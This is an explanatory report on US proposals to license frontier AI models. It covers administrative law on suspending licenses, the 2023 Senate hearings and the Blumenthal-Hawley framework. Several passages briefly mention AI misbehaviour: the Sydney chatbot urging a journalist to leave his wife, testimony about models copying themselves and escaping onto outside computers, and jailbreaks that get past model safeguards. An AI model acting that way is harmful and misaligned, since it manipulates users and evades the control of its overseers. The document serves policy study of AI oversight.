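# Proposals to License Frontier AI in the United States

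## What a license is and what suspending one does

Frontier AI licensing would require companies to get the federal government's permission before training or releasing the most capable AI models. US senators, company executives and think tanks have proposed versions of it since 2023. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

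A permission that an agency can suspend overnight is very different from one that no official can withdraw. Most of the rules that distinguish them come from ordinary administrative law, which predates frontier AI by decades.

### Models, weights and thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. According to *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), a new system starts as a structure of random numbers with no abilities, and gains abilities as its developer trains it on a vast amount of data, using a large cluster of specialized chips. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. For practical purposes, the weights are the model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it.

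Deployment means making the model available to users. A developer can offer the model through a hosted service, keeping the weights on servers it controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer can shut down a hosted service, but it cannot take back weights that others have downloaded.

Any law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers. One way is to set a compute threshold, a limit based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting the original training run and any substantial modification afterward, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law applies.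 But that number is only an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is.

President Trump took a different approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models a voluntary program covers, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyber operations. This comes closer to measuring what worries officials, though no one can test a model until it has been built.

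### What the law counts as a license

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic rules for how federal agencies make regulations and decide cases. Its definition of a license, in section 551(8) of title 5 in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, includes all or part of any agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission." *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, notes that the Act contains little else about licenses. It also reports that federal agencies issue tens of thousands of regulatory permits a year.

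Under this definition, a bill can create a license without using the word if it requires a developer to register or obtain approval before releasing a model. The definition also covers a registration that the agency has no grounds to refuse. People who argue about AI licensing usually use the word more narrowly, to mean government permission without which an activity is unlawful. "Permit" and "authorization" mean the same thing.

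### How suspension differs from a fine or a stop order

In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a license before any appeal is heard. On April 10, 2025, a helicopter belonging to New York Helicopter Charter crashed into the Hudson River. AIN's *FAA Orders Emergency Suspension for NY Helicopter* (2025) reports that the company's director of operations agreed with the FAA to stop flying until federal investigators finished their work, and that the chief executive fired him shortly afterward. The next day the agency suspended the company's air carrier certificate. In the FAA's *Emergency Order of Suspension* (2025), the acting administrator cited an emergency "related to safety in air commerce" and used a provision of aviation law written for emergencies. The company had ten days to appeal to administrative law judges at the National Transportation Safety Board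 (Good Morning America, 2025), but the order grounded it in the meantime.

The FAA acted while the crash was still under investigation. The FAA (2025) gave the firing as part of its reason.

Other remedies would have affected the company differently. A fine punishes a past violation, but a company that pays it can keep flying. In a lawsuit, the victims' families would have had to prove fault, perhaps over years, and would most likely have received money. A recall covers a defective product that customers already have, and the manufacturer can keep selling its other products.

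A stop order is the closest equivalent to suspending a license because it can also halt an activity immediately. But the activity is lawful until the government issues the order, and it becomes lawful again when the order lapses or a court lifts it. For each order, the government has to find the problem and establish grounds for acting.

When an activity requires a license, doing it without one is illegal. A company can't lawfully carry passengers for hire without a certificate, so once the FAA takes the certificate away, every further flight of that kind is illegal. To resume, the company has to win its appeal or satisfy the regulator. Depending on the law behind the license, the agency may carry the formal burden of proof at a hearing, but the helicopters stay grounded during the dispute and the company bears the cost of delay.

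Congress drew some of the same distinctions in the Administrative Procedure Act, which lists fines, seizures of property and the suspension of a license as separate kinds of "sanction." Under section 558(b), an agency may impose a sanction only within the powers Congress has delegated to it and as the law authorizes. An agency therefore needs legal authority to suspend a license, just as it does to levy a fine. If Congress created an AI license without mentioning suspension in the statute, the agency and the developer would probably argue about whether the agency could suspend it.

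### The warning an agency has to give

Section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code gives license holders some protection against losing their licenses without notice. Before withdrawing, suspending, revoking or annulling a license, an agency must tell the holder in writing what facts or conduct may justify the step and give the holder an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance" with the legal requirements.

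*Opportunity for compliance*, a regulation on federal explosives licenses, gives an idea of the ordinary pace. It requires the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to explain why it is considering revocation, and then gives the licensee 15 days to respond with facts, arguments or a proposed adjustment. An agency also cannot avoid section 558(c) by letting a license expire. If the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal properly and on time, the old license stays in force until the agency decides.

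An agency may skip the warning if the license holder acted willfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise." The second exception is so broad that officials worried about a model that helps people break into computer networks could easily invoke it. The warning might therefore protect an AI developer least when the government most wants to act.

Section 558(c) guarantees only a warning and a chance to comply. Whether the license holder gets a hearing, and whether it comes before or after the suspension, depends on the statute that created the license and on constitutional limits. The section applies only to licenses, so a company ordered to stop an activity that never needed permission cannot rely on it. Under section 559, the warning requirement would apply to licenses created by a new AI law unless that law expressly overrode it.

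### Where federal law stands

None of this yet governs the training or release of AI models, because no license exists for either. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Congressional Research Service reported in June 2025 that no enacted federal law set up broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. In early August 2026, a tracker of selected AI bills kept by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent.

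A mandatory licensing system would need to rest on an existing statute or a new law from Congress, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), which predicts that courts would quickly block one that rested on neither. Executive Order 14409 does not invoke such a statute, and Trump did not attempt to create a mandatory licensing system. Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading its provisions on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

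Federal practice has been less clear-cut than the statutes. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models from the developer Anthropic. Members of both parties asked questions about the action in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. The Center for American Progress has argued that nominally voluntary federal review has become a practice of government approval.

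Congress can choose whether to require testing before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills as of December 4. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

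### Five questions to put to a proposal

The answers to five questions determine whether a plan would create a license that the government could suspend, and what a suspension would do.

1. Is the activity unlawful without permission? If a developer can decline to take part and still lawfully release its model, there is no license, whatever the program's name. A duty to test a model and report the results, with a fine for failing to, is not a license either, unless the developer has to wait for an answer before going ahead.

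2. Who holds the permission, and for what? Smith divides the making of a frontier model into acquiring hardware, training and deployment, and a license could attach to any of them. In Smith's illustration, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, while OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to deploy it. Suspending a company's general license could stop all of its frontier work. Suspending the license for one model would leave the rest of the business running. Smith also warns that a license for deployment alone would miss some dangers, such as a rival country stealing a model from a poorly secured cluster.

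3. Who may suspend it, and on what finding? The power might belong to an agency head, a cabinet secretary or a court. The finding probably matters more. It can concern the holder's conduct, such as a broken license condition, or it can concern danger, as in the FAA's emergency order. A developer may follow every rule and still turn out to have released a dangerous model. Smith thought it likely that many models would reveal new capabilities and vulnerabilities after passing their evaluations. If officials could suspend a license only for a violation, they could not reach a model like that.

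4. Does suspension take effect before a hearing, and how fast? The helicopter company lost its certificate four days after the crash and could appeal only afterward, whereas an explosives licensee ordinarily has 15 days to answer before any revocation. With a widely used AI model, delay leaves a dangerous tool within reach of attackers. A mistaken suspension takes a working product away from customers who did nothing wrong.

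5. What must happen to a model already trained, deployed or downloaded? A grounded helicopter stays where it is. A developer that loses permission to deploy a model still has the weights, and its staff could go on using them internally unless the law covers that too. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may have downloaded or modified them, and an order addressed to the developer does not bind those people. Congress could require a developer to cut off access, or to secure or delete its own copies. It could also leave the matter open.

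### A test case

An invented example makes the answers easier to compare. In January, a developer lawfully releases a frontier model. In June, outside researchers show that users can get serious help with cyberattacks by bypassing the safeguards meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. The developer disputes how severe the problem is.

Something close to this has already happened. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the export controls of June 2026 apparently followed Amazon's report of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards.

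The hypothetical case is awkward for a regulator because the developer broke no rule by releasing the model, the evidence comes from outsiders, and by June customers have had five months to build the model into their work. Under the law as it stood in December 2026, officials would have no license to suspend. They could ask the developer to withdraw the model or look for authority to act under other laws.

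Suppose instead that the release had needed a federal license, that the licensing agency had the power to suspend that license, and that Congress had added no special procedure. Ordinarily, the agency would first send the developer the researchers' findings. The developer could then try to demonstrate compliance, by showing that the model helps attackers less than the researchers think, or achieve compliance, by repairing the safeguards. Users would keep their access in the meantime. If the agency concluded that public safety required immediate action, it could suspend the license first, and the two sides would argue about the severity of the problem while the service was off. If the developer had published the weights in January, people who had downloaded them could keep running the model under either procedure.

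## The 2023 Senate testimony for a licensing agency

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate the AI industry. Altman recommended a new federal agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licenses. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them."

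The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing with Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims. Several senators said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

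### How revocation came up

In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, along with incentives to comply. The choice between licensing and registration matters because registration may only require a developer to file a form. The statement did not mention taking licenses away.

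Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, raised the idea of revoking licenses. He compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Congress should empower an agency that issues AI companies a license "and can take it away." He argued that the prospect of being put out of business would give them a reason to behave. Altman replied that an agency should clearly have the power to revoke licenses.

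John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards." His second reform was a set of tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. His third was audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

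Senator Kennedy began by asking the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by regulating it anyway. He then pressed for detail but did not endorse a license.

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman answered that the scheme was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most tasks, rather than for what models could do in 2023. By his account, a new licensing agency might at first have had nothing to license.

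### Where the license requirement would begin

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, said any law would have to define what it covered, and asked Altman for a definition. Altman offered the Senate Judiciary Committee two thresholds. The easier one to write would require a license for any model above a set amount of computing power. Congress or the agency would have to keep adjusting that amount, and Altman said it might have to come down as developers found more efficient algorithms.

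Altman preferred to define the threshold by capability, which he thought was harder but more accurate. The law would list abilities, and a model that had them would need a license. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman suggested the ability to influence a person's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

The first example is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, he had said the models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, and Marcus had cited a paper, not yet peer reviewed, reporting that opinionated language models changed their users' views. If the ability to persuade triggered the requirement, models already on the market might have needed a license.

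Altman wanted the government to consider licensing development as well as release, but a capability threshold works poorly for training because there is no finished model to test. An agency could instead require a license to train models above a compute threshold and a license to release models above a capability threshold, though nobody at the hearing worked out such a scheme.

Marcus suggested another measure, the number of users. He was willing to let companies release a product to a million or 10 million people without the kind of outside review he wanted for 100 million. Problems would then appear while they were still small. Such a rule would cover a cheap model that became popular, but it could miss one with only a few hundred users, even if some of them were skilled attackers.

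### Drug-style review and rules for uses

Marcus wanted products to pass a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of drugs. To get a license, a company would have to make a "safety case" explaining why the benefits of its system outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. Marcus also asked the Senate Judiciary Committee for an agency that would monitor products after release and have authority to recall them.

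Marcus gave the example of Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine, which he said he would have temporarily withdrawn from the market after it urged a New York Times journalist, Kevin Roose, to leave his wife. Microsoft kept it running with new limits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) writes in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that the company ended every conversation after five prompts and then wiped the chatbot's memory. A regulator with the power to suspend a license would also have to choose between shutting a service down and ordering a repair while people keep using it.

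IBM wanted neither a new agency nor a general license. Montgomery argued for what the company called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and assess the impact of high-risk systems. When Graham asked whether these tools should require a license, Montgomery said some potentially should. Asked about a new agency, she said "I don't think so," because regulators already had authority in their own fields.

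Altman (2023) noted in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to Senator Kennedy the month after the hearing, that many existing laws already applied to AI and that officials in medicine, education and employment had begun adapting them. Montgomery told the senators that a bank is responsible for discriminatory lending whether a person or an AI tool made the decision.

Two Democrats pointed out weaknesses in IBM's position. Chris Coons of Delaware said the existing regulators lacked money and many of the powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono observed that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud, so she did not see how a rule about uses would separate the two. The problem is worse for cyberattacks. A use-based rule can bar a hospital or a lender from using a model for a certain purpose, but attackers are already breaking the law, and only a measure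 aimed at the model or its developer would keep them from getting it. By the end of the morning Montgomery had softened, telling Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could "absolutely" imagine the need for a specialized agency.

The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, was more guarded. He warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

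### Recall and shutdown in the July hearing

By July 25, 2023, Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. Opening another hearing that day, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he listed a licensing regime for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development" among the rules he thought both parties could support. A few days earlier, seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them unspecific and unenforceable. He and Hawley later built a legislative framework around licensing.

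Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the senators that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, including tests by third parties and by national security experts in government. He did not explicitly ask for a license, but this requirement would amount to one if a company could not lawfully release a model until the government had accepted the results.

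Amodei's main worry was biological weapons. Over six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity specialists had studied whether AI could supply the expert knowledge that some steps in making such weapons require. They found that the AI tools available at the time could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected AI systems to be able to fill in all of them within two to three years. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened quickly.

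Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, proposed licensing people and organizations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm. Regulators would also allow independent audits and restrict systems with unacceptable risks. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and colleagues published the same month, was more tentative, presenting a license for deployment, and possibly for development, as one option.

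Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, also supported licensing, but put more weight on what should happen after a release. He proposed that the government force companies to recall from the market any system that broke certain rules, with offenses ranging from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. The recall would last until the company could demonstrate that its system would never do the same thing again. Russell admitted to the Senate Judiciary Committee that this could put a company out of business, but he wanted that threat to give companies a strong reason to understand how their systems worked, or to redesign them until they did.

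Russell's recall goes well beyond an ordinary product recall. Owners have to bring in a recalled car, and Blumenthal remembered from his time as an attorney general that many consumers ignored recalls. The developer of a hosted AI model, by contrast, can cut off every user at once. Russell's recall would therefore work much like suspending a license, because the service would be off and it would be up to the developer to get it restored, but the developer would not need to have had a license in the first place.

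Russell also proposed a kill switch, a means of shutting a system down that the law would require someone to activate if the system broke into other computers or replicated itself. Microsoft had used the term "safety brakes" for a similar requirement, and Amodei said that it made sense to him. A suspension withdraws a company's legal permission, but without a kill switch the company might lack the technical means to stop the system and comply with the order.

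### What the testimony left open

The two hearings only partly answer the five questions. The first question is whether the activity would be unlawful without permission. Altman's oral testimony suggests that it would be. He told Ossoff that models above the threshold would need licensing "in a very intense way," but his written testimony allowed for registration instead.

It is less clear who would hold the license. Altman spoke at different times of licensing models, systems and "any effort" above a certain scale. Graham's remark about putting a company out of business implies a license for the whole firm, and Bengio also described it that way.

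The most important gap is the lack of a stated ground for revoking a license. Altman mentioned taking a license away and compliance with safety standards in the same sentence, but did not say that one depended on the other. Pillsbury understood the proposal to mean that the agency could revoke a license when it found that a company or program had violated the standards. That is a natural reading, but it would not allow revocation for a dangerous model that met every standard.

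Amodei came closest to covering that situation. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the science of measuring AI systems was so young that at some point testers would judge a model safe and be wrong, perhaps repeatedly. He therefore wanted a mechanism for recalling or modifying models "if the tests ended up being wrong." This would allow action against a dangerous model even if its developer had done nothing wrong. Amodei did not say who would decide, or how strong the evidence would have to be.

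Altman said almost nothing about procedure in his oral testimony or written statement. He did not say whether a developer would get notice or a hearing, whether it could appeal, or whether the agency could suspend a license as well as revoke it. If Congress had enacted his three points as he gave them, the warning requirement in section 558(c), with its exceptions, would have applied by default.

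Altman was just as brief about models already in use. He told Hawley that OpenAI sometimes had to "pull things back," but he was describing the company's own practice. He did not say whether losing a license would mean shutting down a service immediately, stopping internal use, or only halting new releases.

The proposals differ in how they would handle the test case, in which researchers get past the safeguards of a model already in use. Under Altman's plan, as Pillsbury read it, the agency would first have to find a violation, which would depend on whether its standards required safeguards to withstand attempts to bypass them. Amodei's mechanism would let the agency recall the model or have it modified on the researchers' findings alone. Russell's recall would be the harshest, because the developer would have to prove that the failure could never happen again. He expected developers to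 protest that this was too hard, and said, "This is no excuse." Such proof might be impossible for language models of the kind he described, whose inner workings nobody understands, and the suspension would then be permanent.

### Capture by the largest companies

Hawley distrusted the idea of an agency because, in his view, federal agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate, a problem known as regulatory capture. He proposed instead that Congress create a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue the company responsible.

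One exchange at the May hearing shows how regulatory capture can begin. After Altman described the agency he proposed, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run it. Altman said that he loved his current job, but that OpenAI would be happy to recommend qualified people. Few people outside the industry had the expertise, and a regulator that has to recruit from a handful of companies will tend to see risks as they do.

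Compliance costs can also lead to regulatory capture. Marcus warned the Senate Judiciary Committee about rules that look serious but achieve little, except to burden small companies so heavily that "only the big players can do it." Altman had just raised the same danger and said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, leaving room for startups, independent researchers and open-source projects. The threshold he had described to Ossoff was meant to separate the two groups. He also saw some benefit in having only a few developers at the frontier, because the government would have fewer to watch.

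A threshold protects companies that stay below it, but not a startup that is about to catch up with OpenAI. Such a startup is the competitor an established company would most like to slow down. The burden of a license on that startup would depend on how much testing the agency required and how long it took to decide.

Marcus did not think lawsuits could replace an agency. He said litigation can take a decade or more and existing law has gaps, such as on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a $100 billion judgment would change a company's behavior long before any verdict. That may be right for harms that a court can price afterward, but it is less convincing for a biological attack, where the damage could exceed what any company could pay. The model would also normally keep running during a lawsuit.

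In July, Blumenthal suggested having both a licensing agency and a private right to sue. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that agencies often become captives of industry and that letting people sue is a good check on them, and the witnesses nodded. If an agency had grown too close to a developer to suspend its dangerous model, people harmed by the model could still go to court.

### Whether an agency could judge a model

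The value of a license depends on the quality of the test behind it. Amodei wanted mandatory testing but acknowledged that the tests were poor. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it was hard to detect everything an AI system might do wrong without first releasing it widely, and that a wide release created the risk. He said the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp" without better measurement.

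Who does the testing also matters. Anthropic had spent months with leading biosecurity experts to find out what its model could do, while Blumenthal recalled hearing of a company that used graduate students for the same task. Amodei declined to criticize other companies, but said a test can seem reliable and later prove unreliable.

Russell gives an example of hidden weakness from his own research group's work. Some programs for the board game Go had ratings more than 1,000 points above the best human player. The group showed that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would give a human opponent no trouble. An examiner who had tested such a program only against ordinary play would have passed it. Finding a way around a chatbot's safeguards is similar, and far more people can try after a release.

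Russell estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into companies pursuing AGI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and concluded that no government agency could match the developers' resources.

Amodei replied that Congress should fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal government's measurement laboratory, and design a process that could incorporate new knowledge, as aviation regulators did when they learned why planes crashed. Bengio thought the uncertainty was a reason to have an agency, since Congress could not write in 2023 the rules it would need two or three years later. Russell wanted developers to lose access to the market whenever a system broke the rules, so that they would spend their own money on the missing science of how to control it.

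Together, the replies support the power to suspend more strongly than approval before release. If tests often miss dangers, some approvals will be wrong, and officials will need a way to reverse them when actual use reveals a danger. The agency might also take a safe model off the market because of a test that later proved wrong, and neither hearing discussed what it would then owe the developer or its customers.

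### Models that anyone can download

Open models raise a harder problem, because a suspension cannot stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a developer hosting its own model can monitor how people use it, change what the model will do, and cut off a user who misuses it. Once the developer releases the weights, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands."

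Bengio added that training a model might cost $100 million, but once it is published, someone who downloads it can cheaply adapt it to a new task, such as posting as an internet troll. Blumenthal mentioned a group that had modified Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, to produce sexual images of people without their consent.

The objection to licensing is that it would sacrifice the benefits of openness to control a few dangerous models. All the witnesses who discussed the matter acknowledged those benefits. Bengio had advocated open source throughout his career and thought that dangerous code was a tiny minority of what people published. Amodei thought the open models released by then posed relatively limited risks. Both wanted restrictions only for the largest models. Amodei doubted that "open source" was the right name for these, since the term normally suggests small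 developers and these models came from companies that spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

That narrows the objection but does not remove it. If Congress wants an agency to be able to effectively suspend any frontier model license, it cannot let license holders publish the weights. The decision about openness then has to come before release, when there is the least evidence of danger. Such a rule would also suit some companies better than others. OpenAI already shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, according to Altman's written testimony, and sold access through its own services. Meta, which had released its LLaMA models, would have had to change its business.

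Russell suggested using liability to address part of the problem. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb, he said, a warning on the label would not excuse the company. Liability might make a developer reconsider publishing a dangerous model, but it would not retrieve the copies once the model was published.

### Altman's change of position

In May 2025 Altman testified before senators again and warned against rules that would slow American companies down. He had raised the same concern before the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023. When Welch asked what dangers an AI agency might bring, Altman's first answer was that it could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress." He presented this then as a risk to manage while building the agency.

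## The Blumenthal-Hawley framework and their 2025 bill

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley turned the licensing idea from their hearings into a one-page outline, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, dates it to September 7, 2023. The outline calls for a license but doesn't mention revoking one. Two years later, the senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would ban companies from releasing advanced models unless they took part in federal testing, but would not require a license.

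### What the one-page framework would license

According to the page from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," such as GPT-4 (released by OpenAI that March), or models "used in high-risk situations," such as facial recognition. The senators combined Altman's idea of licensing powerful models with something like IBM's idea of regulating risky uses. They did not define "sophisticated" or "high-risk."

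The senators also left it unclear whether they wanted a license or a registration. The heading in their framework refers to a "licensing regime," but the text only requires companies to register and does not make it unlawful to develop or release a model without a license. Readers assumed that they meant a license. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Oversight of AI* (2023), told clients that companies would have to register and then "pursue a license."

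To qualify for a license, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. These programs concern the company's procedures, and the framework sets no safety standard for the model itself. A developer could therefore meet every condition and still release a dangerous model if its careful testing missed the danger.

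The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses." Taken literally, that phrase covers applicants but not companies that already have a license. The senators may not have intended to exclude license holders, but a statute would need to cover them, since most evidence for suspending a license would appear after a model is released.

The body's staff would have to follow "strong conflict of interest rules" meant to limit regulatory capture and the movement of people between the regulator and the companies it oversees. This was a response to Hawley's complaint in May about captured agencies, and the framework also includes the right to sue, which he had preferred to an agency. The senators had not written the rules, and they did not say whether staff could own shares in AI companies or how long they would have to wait before joining one. Making the body independent of the president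 would also raise constitutional problems.

The framework does not address suspending or revoking a license. It does not specify the grounds, who would have the power to act, whether a company would get notice or a hearing, or what would happen to models already in use. Another part of the framework would make companies liable through "oversight body enforcement" when their models cause harm, which could mean fines, loss of a license or both. A statute with this wording would have left unclear whether anyone could suspend a license.

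The framework requires "safety brakes" for high-risk uses. Its examples are notice that AI is making a decision and a right to human review, whereas Microsoft used the phrase to mean a shutdown mechanism.

### What Microsoft wanted licensed

Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on the framework on September 12, 2023. Blumenthal told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. He asked the witnesses whether a licensing regime would be sufficient and what powers the oversight body would need.

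Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, answered the first part. He called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not enough for every problem, since the FDA, for example, would still have to judge AI in medicine. He compared the license to a driver's license, but only to explain the need for permission before starting, although states also suspend driver's licenses. His written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), supports the framework's licensing regime but does not mention suspension or revocation either.

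Jon Ossoff, the Georgia Democrat who had asked Altman for a definition in May, wanted to know who would hold the license, which could cover training a model, selling access to it, or building it into a product. Brad Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy. Ossoff asked whether Microsoft would need one to put a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the GPT model would need one before anyone could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter, and compared this to the FAA certifying a new Boeing plane before United Airlines can fly it. For training, he suggested only that developers might have to tell an independent authority when a run began and ended.

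On that account, the license applies to a particular model. But the framework's conditions suggest a license for the whole company, because they concern company-wide programs. Nobody at the hearing addressed the difference.

Microsoft had gone further in May. Its blueprint *Governing AI*, published nine days after Altman first testified, endorses his call for licenses and proposes them for both training and deployment. Developers would notify the regulator before large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, have inside and outside experts test the model, and monitor it after release. Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold and replacing it with one based on capability "in short order."

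The blueprint also calls for licensing the data centers where developers train and run these models. Developers could use only licensed facilities, whose operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety. Operators could help the regulator confirm that their customers had the right licenses, and might have to report any use of computing power large enough to be a major training run.

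This second license could make suspending the first more effective. If an agency suspended a model's license and the developer stalled, the agency could turn to the data center operator, which could cut off the computing power and would have its own license to protect. Microsoft made a narrower version of this argument for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids, saying the data center operator should be able to intervene if the application's safeguards failed.

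Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the design. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, for OpenAI's exclusive use, and it could have obtained a data center license more easily than a new competitor. The blueprint partly addresses this by allowing developers and infrastructure operators to build their own facilities and get them licensed. The number that could afford to do so would depend on the security standards, which Microsoft left for later.

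William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, doubted that regulators could control AI this way. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that no company or nation "controls a chokepoint to AI development," and that the parameters of even very large models would fit on a large USB drive. He argued that developers who could not create a model in the United States would create it elsewhere, so the government could effectively regulate the use and deployment of models but would struggle to regulate their creation. Nvidia sold chips around the world and had its own reasons to oppose controls on training. But Dally was right that models are easy to copy and move, and a data center license would not help an agency stop a copy from running on unlicensed machines.

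Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, objected to relying on procedures such as audits, assessments and certifications. He considered them half measures, necessary but not sufficient, because companies turn them into "box-checking exercises" that leave their business models unchanged. He wanted Congress to ban some uses, including emotion recognition and predictive policing, and to ask whether certain systems should exist before designing guardrails for them. Hartzog praised the framework for using several tools at once, but his criticism applies directly to its license conditions.

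Hawley pressed Brad Smith on why parents should trust Bing's chatbot with 13-year-olds after the Sydney episode. Smith replied that Microsoft had fixed that problem the next day and that he was not asking for trust: "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. A power to suspend adds little when a company admits a fault and can fix it overnight, but it matters when the company disputes the danger or cannot fix it.

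### Whom to cover

A threshold based on the most powerful models leaves out smaller models that are dangerous in one respect. Brad Smith gave the Senate Judiciary Committee the example of an academic who builds an open-source model that does four things well, where GPT-4 might do 10,000. It would need fewer chips and less data, but someone might use it to create a virus that could spread around the world. Smith did not want licenses to be so hard to get that only a few big companies had them, and he did not want to require them of people who did not need them. He said that deciding who needs a license was one of the hard questions, and he did not answer it.

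In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, wanted Congress to write specific criteria into the law and let the oversight body adjust them, partly to keep up with more efficient algorithms. It also proposed a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those that detect fraud or forecast demand.

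The center endorsed licenses for "advanced general-purpose AI models like GPT-4" but left out the framework's other group, models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A facial recognition system that misidentifies suspects can ruin lives without threatening a catastrophe, so it might qualify for the center's fast track even though it is one of the senators' two examples of what to license. An agency that licensed both groups would have to judge them by different standards.

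The center also said the licensing body should examine the technical safeguards and their limitations, the model's security, and its dangerous capabilities, including writing malicious software. With those findings in the license file, officials could compare later discoveries with what the developer had told them. The framework's four programs might not produce such a record.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, thought that Congress first had to define safety, responsibility and harm. It suggested starting with its work on the AI Incident Database, a catalog of past AI failures. The advice is also sound for suspension, because an agency needs a definition of harm to decide that a model has become too harmful to stay in use. But because the database covers past incidents, it is a poor guide to dangers that nobody has yet seen.

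### Revocation for dominant platforms

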